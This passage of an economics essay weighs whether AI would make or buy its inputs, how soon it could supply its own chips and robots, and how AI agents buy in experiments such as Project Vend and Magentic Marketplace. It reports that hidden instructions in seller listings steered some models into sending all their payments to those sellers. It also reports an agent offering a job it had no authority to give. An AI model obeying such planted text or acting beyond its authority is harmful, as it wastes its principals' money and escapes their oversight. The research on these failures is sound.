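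The saving in this example comes from avoiding a check, not from avoiding the effort of passing work back and forth. The paper includes the cost of passing work between people only when it considers how firms might redesign jobs. In that part, AI can make jobs broader by taking over the steps that need special skills, or narrower by making work easier to pass on. Coase found the same ambiguity in the telephone.

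A purchase can break up a sequence in the same way. To buy the second step from someone else, an AI would have to stop after the first, describe the unfinished work well enough for a stranger to continue it, and check the result. It might do better to do the whole sequence itself, or to buy all three steps from one supplier. Avoiding interruptions is therefore a reason to make or buy more of the steps together, and doesn't always favour making.

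The example also includes the cost of the person's time but not of the AI's attempts. Extra attempts cost a firm with a flat-rate subscription almost nothing. But an AI that is short of compute would use a lot of it on three failed attempts for every success, so it would have more reason to leave the second step to a person.

### Purchases too small to arrange

In the worked model, trade costs took a fixed proportion of each shipment, but many real costs are the same whatever the size of the order. The AI in the top row of that model's table can exchange an hour of its work for 731 hours of human work, so it gets an hour of human work for about five seconds of its own. If arranging the purchase takes the AI longer than that, it spends more time on the arrangements than on the work it gives in exchange.

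The purchase can still be worthwhile, because the AI saves the time it would have spent making the good. How long it can spend on arrangements and still benefit from buying depends on how much faster it is than a person.

| AI's speed relative to a person | AI time to do an hour of human work | AI time to pay for it | AI time left for arranging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 360 seconds | 5 seconds | 355 seconds |
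| 100 times | 36 seconds | 5 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 500 times | 7.2 seconds | 4.9 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| 700 times | 5.1 seconds | 4.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

If the AI takes 30 seconds to arrange each purchase of an hour's work, it should buy only goods it can make less than about 103 times as fast as people can. Those 30 seconds would seem trivial to a human buyer, but at the same relative wage they cut the share of goods the AI buys from 93 per cent to about 51 per cent.

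This cost includes only time taken away from the AI's other work. If a supplier takes two days to answer a message, the AI can work on other things while it waits. It may lose something from the delay, but not two days of work.

The time spent arranging a purchase matters much less when the AI orders in bulk. If it orders a hundred hours of work at a time and still spends 30 seconds on each order, it spends only 0.3 seconds for each hour bought. It should then buy goods at which it is up to about 689 times as fast as people, which brings the share back to 92 per cent. Bulk ordering is easiest with standard goods. Coase observed that a buyer can specify most of what matters about a commodity in advance, but often can't do this for a service. An AI might therefore buy a million identical bolts but do a thousand different odd jobs itself.

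The AI can also leave the buying to someone whose time costs less. Shahidi and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons people will use AI agents, and it applies equally when a powerful AI delegates to a simpler one. If the simpler AI shops competently and its time costs a hundredth as much, 30 seconds of its arranging again costs the same as 0.3 seconds of the powerful AI's time. The AI could also hire people to do the arranging. For a good that it makes 100 times as fast as a person, it could pay for six hours of human help with arranging each hour of work and still come out ahead.

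But a delegate has to know what the AI wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI stand-ins search for partners on people's behalf but represent them slightly inaccurately. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves than by having a stand-in search an unlimited number. A delegate is therefore more useful for buying steel than for choosing a research partner. An AI could send an exact copy of itself, but the copy's time would be as expensive as its own.

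For varied work, a long-term contract may be cheaper than either bulk orders or delegated buying. The AI could agree terms once and decide later what it wants done. Coase thought firms tend to appear when a buyer can't specify a service in advance and instead acquires the right to direct it. By his definition, an AI that hired people on such terms would be producing in-house, but it would still be paying for human work.

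## How soon AI could supply its own chips, power and machines

Skill at managing production helps an AI replace its suppliers only if it can also make what they supply. No leading AI developer can yet make the chips its models run on. To stop buying, an AI would have to make the chips, the machines that make the chips and the parts for those machines, and it would need power and buildings for all of them.

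### One chip and its suppliers

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides chipmaking into design, fabrication and packaging. Design produces a detailed plan of a chip's circuits. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs the chips it sells, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Fabrication turns the plan into circuits on silicon, and far fewer companies can do it. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), nearly all of the world's AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan.

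TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and one can weigh 165 tons. The chip's most expensive component is its high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the memory to the processor in a step called packaging. Other firms then put the chip in a server, build the data centre and supply the electricity. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts. By late 2025, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

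All these suppliers have to expand together, because a shortage of one part holds up the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. By the end of 2025, memory was probably the tightest constraint.

The scarcest parts can make up a tiny share of the economy. Epoch AI's *AI chip components* estimates that four large chip designers spent about $53 billion on components in 2025, or roughly 0.05 per cent of world output. Nearly every advanced AI system needs those components.

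### What AI companies have brought in-house

Google and Amazon now design their own chips. This lets them tailor the chips to their own work and rely less on Nvidia, but TSMC still makes them. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. Those chips needed the same fabrication and memory as other companies' chips.

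Chip design is probably the first step an AI could take over completely, because it is mostly thinking and software. Genewein and colleagues say AI has already improved circuits in production chips. But an AI that could design a chip in a day would still have to wait for a factory to make it.

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the filing for the company's planned share sale also reveals plans to set up its own data centres. The $567 billion is about fourteen times what Anthropic now spends in a year. For now it rents much of its capacity, even from a rival. Epoch AI lists it as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI. With its own data centres, Anthropic would not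 need to rent them from others, but it would still depend on the companies that make the chips.

The most ambitious attempt to go further is Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX are planning in Texas. According to Yu's *Inside Terafab* (2026), it is meant to secure the compute that Elon Musk's companies need. EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (2026) reports that construction began in Austin in April 2026 and that production will be in Grimes County. The plan there includes an initial investment of $16.8 billion and at least 3,000 jobs.

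AI companies leave fabrication to TSMC because they lack the know-how and a factory takes years to build. Money alone doesn't explain it, since Anthropic spends more than $16.8 billion on compute every six months. If Terafab succeeds, its owners will have replaced one supplier but will depend directly on several others, including ASML if they want to make the most advanced chips.

Huawei's experience suggests that replacing the whole chain is hard. After American export controls restricted its access to TSMC, Huawei began making its AI chips through a separate set of manufacturers. These accounted for about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Chinese buyers have also continued to smuggle in chips from the old chain. By Epoch AI's median estimate,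 smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total computing power at the end of 2025. However, an AI with millions of expert copies might learn faster than Huawei's human engineers.

### What the growth figures imply

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT led to a surge in demand. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and sales may be pausing before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

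The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's measure of agent capacity includes how well a chip handles memory and communicates with other chips, as well as how fast it calculates. AI companies get these improvements by buying newer hardware, so this faster growth doesn't mean that AI is becoming less dependent on its suppliers.

An AI could, by contrast, improve its algorithms without new hardware. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, an AI that bought no more chips could still double its effective compute about every eight months. But it would have to find those improvements with the chips it had, which would get harder as experiments grew larger. Those chips would stay useful for some time. Epoch AI found that leading chip designs were used to train frontier models for a median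 of 3.9 years after their release. An AI that lost its suppliers would therefore slow down, but it could keep running and improving for some time.

A single company can increase its computing power faster than the chip industry expands for a while by taking a larger share of the industry's output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total stock tripled in 2025. Suppose a company has a tenth of the world's computing power and grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. It would have all the world's computing power after eight years, and from then on it could grow only as fast as chipmakers expanded.

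Memory is already approaching this kind of limit. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) describes forecasts by the market researcher IDC. Long-term agreements and committed AI orders now take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the main kinds of memory and storage chip. IDC expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, mainly because of demand from AI data centres. It doesn't expect supply to ease until the second half of 2028, partly because new capacity will probably go to AI and servers first.

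AI companies can get more memory by outbidding phone makers. But if they already buy half of all memory, this can at most double their supply. After that, they need new factories, which belong to the memory makers.

Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reports that AI and cloud companies are increasingly signing contracts to buy memory for the next three to five years. This suggests that they expect to keep buying it. A company that expected to make its own memory by 2028 would have less reason to sign such a contract, though it might still want one as insurance.

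### From human builders to robots that build robots

All these figures describe an industry that people run. If AI could do the work of its engineers and builders, a new supply chain might grow much faster. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, who work at the research organisation Forethought, call this an industrial explosion. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide it into three phases:

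1. AI directs human labour. People still do the physical work, but AI systems plan it and tell them what to do.
2. Autonomous replicators take over. Robots and factories build more robots and factories without human workers.
3. Atomically precise manufacturing, the technology behind Drexler's nanofactory, replaces ordinary factories.

In the first phase, an AI would buy more human work than before, because its plans would be worth little without people to carry them out. In the second phase, it could stop buying human work, although AIs might still buy from each other. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week, along with the natural resources that could limit them.

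Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a detailed estimate for the second phase. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with tables of the machines and buildings each industry uses. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, assumes the economy reinvests everything it makes, and calculates the fastest rate at which all its industries could grow together.

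The resulting economy doubles its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consume half the output, it doubles every 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories are useless without extra workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce. A robot that cost $30,000 and worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

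This growth needs no new inventions. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. Binder's calculation suggests this is partly because a second robot factory is no harder to build than the first until resources run short, whereas software discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

But the tables list only what each industry buys, so they don't show how long a newcomer would take to master its methods. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly affect the growth rate. That finding doesn't cover the case where nobody can make enough of them at any price, which Huawei's difficulties suggest could last for some years.

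The growth would also start slowly. In Binder's model, production as a whole takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two the second. Investors would initially bid up the price of machinery, and factories might hire more people. An AI trying to become self-sufficient would at first buy an exceptionally large amount from other producers.

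An AI would have few robots to start with. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but from such a small base that the trend means little. Arm production was doubling every eight years. The most comparable surges in demand, such as the mobilisation for the Second World War, sped up production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. These estimates assume that people still run the factories, so they are more relevant to the first phase than to the second.

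### How short the doubling time could get

The researcher Carl Shulman expects faster growth than Binder does. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, he argues that the growth rate would depend on how quickly the machine economy could copy all its parts. He suggests that every few months could be a conservative estimate, since some complex living things copy themselves in days. Living things show that rapid copying is physically possible, but they are made of materials that assemble themselves in water at ordinary temperatures. Copying a steelworks or a chip factory as quickly may require very different technology.

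In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every thousand years once they farmed, and every fifteen years after they industrialised. Farming shortened the doubling time about 250-fold, and industry about 67-fold. Binder's yearly doubling would shorten it only 15-fold. A weekly doubling would shorten it 780-fold, more than either earlier change. Two past changes are too few to establish a pattern, but they make it hard to dismiss yearly doublings just because they are unprecedented.

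Rapid growth can't go on for long on Earth. Shulman puts human energy use at about 10^13 watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17. Collecting 5 to 10 per cent of that sunlight would bring energy use close to the most Earth could sustain, because the planet has to get rid of the waste heat. Energy use could therefore grow 1,000-fold to 2,000-fold, which is ten to eleven doublings. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the limit in about a decade, and one that doubled it every week would reach it in less than three months.

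Governments could delay construction long before that by refusing permits. Shulman replies that at least one country would probably allow it, because doing so could make that country enormously rich and powerful, and he mentions how fast the United Arab Emirates built Dubai. Binder makes the same argument about American states competing with each other. This is a good reason to doubt that permits would stop the growth everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect the countries that allow it to have the best chipmakers, most of which are now in Taiwan and South Korea.

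### A closed loop of companies

An industrial economy could become independent of people even if no single AI in it became independent of the others. In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines two automated companies. One buys steel from the other to make mining robots, and the other buys those robots to make steel. They could keep expanding until they had covered the universe with steel and robots that nobody wanted.

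The two companies in this loop buy everything they need from each other. Both may gain as much from trade as the countries in Ricardo's example, yet people sell them nothing.

Alexander doubts that such a loop would form. The real economy is far more complicated than two firms, and he is unsure whether enough industries could form a closed loop. He also argues that every company ultimately serves some human demand, because the first companies must sell to people, the next must sell to those companies, and so on. A rich person could pay for a closed loop but would have no reason to want one.

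That last step looks too optimistic. Binder points out that an automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, so a government might pay for a loop that needed no foreign suppliers or human workers. An AI with its own goals could also pay for one. Alexander himself imagines a philanthropist setting up an automated charity to support mathematical research, and expects it to have only as much influence as its share of the money. But that share would grow if the charity reinvested everything while people consumed most of their income.

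### The last 5 per cent

Suppose an AI owns $10 billion of robot factories, which can make 95 per cent by value of what is needed to build more. The AI has to buy the other 5 per cent, which we assume is chips. With enough chips, the factories can double every year, as in Binder's estimate. In the first year, adding $10 billion of factories takes $0.5 billion of chips.

If chipmakers can sell the AI at most $5 billion of chips a year, the rule is

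most it can add in a year = chips it can buy ÷ share it has to buy

which here is $5 billion ÷ 0.05, or $100 billion. The AI doesn't notice this limit for four years. In the fifth year, it has $160 billion of factories and would need $8 billion of chips to double them. It can buy only $5 billion, so it adds $100 billion of factories that year and every year afterwards.

The table compares this with three other cases. In one, the chip supply starts at $5 billion and grows 20 per cent a year. In another, the supply is fixed, but the AI has to buy only 1 per cent of its inputs. In the last, the AI buys none of its inputs. The values are in billions of dollars.

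| End of year | Buys 5%, fixed supply | Buys 5%, supply grows 20% a year | Buys 1%, fixed supply | Buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 6 | 360 | 569 | 640 | 640 |
| 8 | 560 | 1,226 | 1,640 | 2,560 |
| 10 | 760 | 2,172 | 2,640 | 10,240 |

In the tenth year, the AI that buys 5 per cent from a fixed supply grows by only 15 per cent, and its growth rate keeps falling. If the supply grows 20 per cent a year, the AI's growth slows towards the same 20 per cent. Cutting the bought share from 5 per cent to 1 per cent lets the AI add five times as much each year, which postpones the limit by a little over two doublings. Eliminating the last 1 per cent matters more than eliminating the first 95, because it removes the limit altogether and the AI keeps doubling until it runs short of energy or materials.

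The chipmakers might also speed up. The AI could sell them robots, and if they used the robots to double their output every year, the AI would never reach the limit and would have little reason to learn to make chips. Hanson expects suppliers to keep up in this way.

A share measured by value can also change quickly. If chips became ten times as expensive and nothing else did, their share of the cost of a new factory would rise from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will rise from 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68 per cent in 2027, partly because of rising prices. The seller of the last part that a buyer can't make can charge a great deal for it, which gives the buyer a strong reason to learn to make it.

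The last 5 per cent might be human work instead of chips. Binder considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. Workers replaced by machines elsewhere can all move to those tasks, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of people. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over four years. Binder expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then. If they hadn't, people who could do those tasks would be in a very strong position to demand higher pay.

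### What would show that self-sufficiency was close

Designing chips, owning data centres and spending heavily on factories are weak evidence of progress towards self-sufficiency. AI companies could design all their own chips and own all their data centres but still depend on TSMC and ASML for every new chip. A company that spends heavily on factories may be buying machines made by others.

Better evidence would come from the parts that are hardest to replace. If an AI company produced advanced chips without buying lithography machines from ASML, or made its own high-bandwidth memory in large quantities, it would have removed a limit that now applies to everyone. It would also be informative if memory buyers stopped renewing their five-year agreements while still expanding their data centres, because they would probably have found another source, which could be their own factories.

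For robots, the key figure is how quickly production of ordinary industrial arms grows. If production began to double every year instead of every eight years, and the factories hired few extra workers, robots would probably be doing much of the work of making robots. Employment is a separate measure of whether the supply chain still needs people. Terafab's plan for at least 3,000 jobs is one benchmark for a large chip complex.

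The most direct test would be to cut a group of factories off from all deliveries except raw materials and see whether the group could still expand. The test would have to last years, because a well-stocked factory can run for a long time on spare parts.

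## How AI agents buy today

AI systems can't yet make chips or machines for themselves, but some already choose goods, negotiate prices and hire people. The best-documented cases are experiments in which a company gives an AI agent a business to run or has agents trade with each other. The sums are small, but the experiments give some idea of how well current AI agents buy.

### An AI shopkeeper

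In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over a messaging service. It could also pay Andon Labs by the hour to restock the fridge. Its instructions called it the owner, but the law treats an AI as property, so the money and stock must have belonged to the companies. Andon Labs secretly acted as the wholesaler, so Claudius never had to bargain with an independent supplier.

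Claudius was good at finding sellers. When asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It was much worse at judging prices. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius took its steepest loss by buying a large number of them and pricing them below what it had paid. It also let customers talk it into discounts. When one of them questioned a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

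Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost and compare suppliers' prices in a web browser. Weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Its quotes then had higher prices and longer delivery times, but were more realistic. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay, so that a person would check every purchase.

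Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

Both agents remained easy to mislead. An engineer proposed a contract to buy 400 pounds of onions in January at a fixed price of 65 cents a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. The agents were ready to sign when a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them $10 an hour to act as a security officer, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal also tested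 the system and, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which makes them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. This explains the discounts better than it explains the onion contract. It also suggests that the problems are fixable, since Anthropic hadn't trained any of these models to run a shop.

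### Agents that hire people

Andon Labs next tried a real shop. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude models, chose the products, prices and opening hours. To staff the shop with people, it advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire, according to Blooloop.

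Legally, however, Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the company guarantees the pay of the two full-time workers Luna chose. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna repeatedly warned an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts and then recommended dismissal, but people reviewed and carried out the decision. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post written in Luna's name, says the agent makes most daily decisions without human input but consults "the Board" when its tools fail or it is unsure about strategy.

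Luna's purchases included card games, tinned seafood and, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), too many candles. Good Morning America reported early spending of about $15,000 on stock, sales of $2,000 and rent of about $7,500 a month. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, a Slashdot headline described the store as having no customers and losing money fast.

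In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But it sometimes ordered too much bread and sometimes ordered it too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. By May, Mona had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, and the café had taken $5,700 in sales.

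Andon Labs thinks Mona orders too much because it loses track of past orders once they no longer fit in the text it can process at once. Other mistakes came from not understanding the kitchen. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

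These losses don't prove that an AI buys worse than a person would. Andon Labs didn't give a human manager the same budget and premises, and many new shops and cafés lose money at first. Its founders also say they run these experiments early to find failures. The orders for gloves and eggs are better evidence of poor buying than the losses, because a competent human manager would be unlikely to place them.

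RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands and other physical work. An agent can search for workers and offer them jobs, and a third party holds the payment in escrow until the work is done. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) notes that the site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. That figure counts everyone who offered to work, whether or not they found any. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing. Heise's *Rent a human* adds that people, rather than agents, write some of the requests and that some of the tasks are nonsense. The company's description on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator mentions collecting data for robotics companies and helping to run an AI-managed laundromat.

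Competition between so many workers is likely to keep pay low. Cheap hiring also helps criminals. As *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* points out, criminals used to have to find accomplices through slow and risky channels. An agent could split a harmful job into steps that each look innocent to the person doing them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists liability for an agent's unlawful or dangerous instructions as an open question. It also warns against generalising from early measurements of abuse on a single site.

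### Agents that buy from other agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study what happens when both buyers and sellers use AI. In the larger version, 100 agents shop for customers and 300 represent businesses. Some simulations use restaurants and others use building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one with imaginary money.

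The researchers score each purchase by

benefit to the customer = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If the meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40. A customer whose agent buys the meal for $18 gains $22 if the restaurant meets every requirement, but loses $18 if it lacks a required feature such as live music.

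When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches for its customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With an ordinary search, the leading companies' models did worse, but still beat a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Talking to the sellers helped because the agents could ask about details the listings left out, such as parking and music.

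When the search returned a hundred businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, although Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to ask many sellers for quotes because asking takes so little effort.

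They also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and they rarely chose the third. If prices were spread evenly between $15 and $25, an agent that accepted the first offer would pay $20 on average. One that took the cheapest of three would pay $17.50, and one that took the cheapest of ten would pay about $15.90. If buyers don't wait, sellers gain more by answering quickly than by charging less.

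A marketplace could reduce this advantage by collecting all the offers before showing any to the buyer. In *Diagon* (2026), a testbed where AI agents pay each other to do tasks, agents submit sealed bids. If a task gets no bids, the reward rises until an agent accepts the task.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether sellers could cheat. Some listings contained invented awards or reviews, and others contained hidden instructions telling agents to buy from that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their payments to sellers that used hidden instructions. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at both resisting manipulation and comparing offers.

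Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) studied AI agents trading real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week with no human intervention and agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the goods in person. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. The choice matched his taste, but the agent had no information about what he owned.

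Anthropic ran the same market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of these runs, some people had agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and others had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, an item sold for $2.68 more when Opus represented the seller, and for $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

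People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. In the example of designs and machine parts, both sides gained over a wide range of prices. A better negotiator can take more of that gain while the other side still thinks the price is fair. If this also holds when people sell their work to an AI, they could receive low pay without knowing the AI would have paid more.

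### Buying what they cannot make

Claudius, Luna and Mona have no bodies, so they hire people to fill fridges and serve coffee. They have an absolute disadvantage in physical work, so the shops and cafés don't test the argument from comparative advantage, which is about an AI that would be better at the work than the people it pays.

Their office work doesn't test it either. Luna contacts suppliers, sets prices and updates the shop's website itself, and an agent in Project Vend designed T-shirts and hats before ordering them. These agents do the digital work themselves and buy the physical work, as we would expect whether they were weighing opportunity costs or just doing whatever work they could.

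The closest thing to a make-or-buy decision came in the second phase of Project Vend. Customers wanted metal cubes with logos, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to add the logos in-house, which made it much easier to sell the cubes at a profit. But an agent that can't operate such a machine would still need to pay a person to use it. And when people own the business and approve its purchases, the company using the AI decides what to make and what to buy, rather than the AI itself.

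*Diagon* forbids agents to do their own tasks, so they can't choose between doing a task and buying it. A better test would let an agent either do each task itself, using compute it could use for something else, or pay a slower agent or a person to do it. Researchers could then see whether the agent bought the work whenever the price was below the opportunity cost of doing it itself. The test would need to include tasks that the agent did better than any seller, because the theory's surprising claim is about those.

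### Whether agents make markets cheaper to use

These experiments are more informative about transaction costs. In Project Deal, 69 people were interviewed for less than ten minutes each, which comes to less than four minutes of human time for each of the 186 deals. Few people could sell a used bicycle that quickly by themselves. But the buyers and sellers were colleagues, and Anthropic had promised that the exchanges would take place, so nobody had to worry much about fraud or enforcement. Anthropic says the legal framework for agents that trade on people's behalf doesn't exist yet. Between strangers, the lack of one could add back some of the transaction costs that the agents saved.

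Bad purchases could cancel the rest. Suppose arranging an order costs $10 when a person does it and $1 when an agent does it, but some of the agent's orders turn out to be worthless. If the person never makes such a mistake, using the agent saves money only if

share of orders wasted < $9 ÷ value of each order

| Value of each order | Largest share the agent can waste and still save money |
|---|---|
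| $20 | 45% |
| $100 | 9% |
| $1,000 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | 0.09% |

An unreliable agent can therefore be good enough for small purchases and far too risky for large ones. Small purchases are also the hardest for people to justify spending time on, so AI may lower the cost of buying office supplies and odd jobs well before it lowers the cost of buying industrial machinery. For larger orders, a business can have a person check the agent's choice, as Anthropic did, but then it has to pay for the checking.

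The agent's running costs matter too. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona costs at least as much to run as the café takes in. Almost any manager would cost too much with so few customers, and a busier café could spread the expense over more sales. Still, a small business may not save enough on purchasing to pay for an agent that runs all day.

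Some of the agents' mistakes would do just as much harm if they made things instead of buying them. An AI that loses track of how many gloves it has ordered would also lose track of the parts in its own factory, so a better memory would help with both. Learning to wait for several offers and ignore false advertising would mainly help with buying. An AI that couldn't do this would have a reason to make more of its own inputs. But it would still have to manage its own agents, and Claudius's chief executive was no harder to persuade than Claudius.
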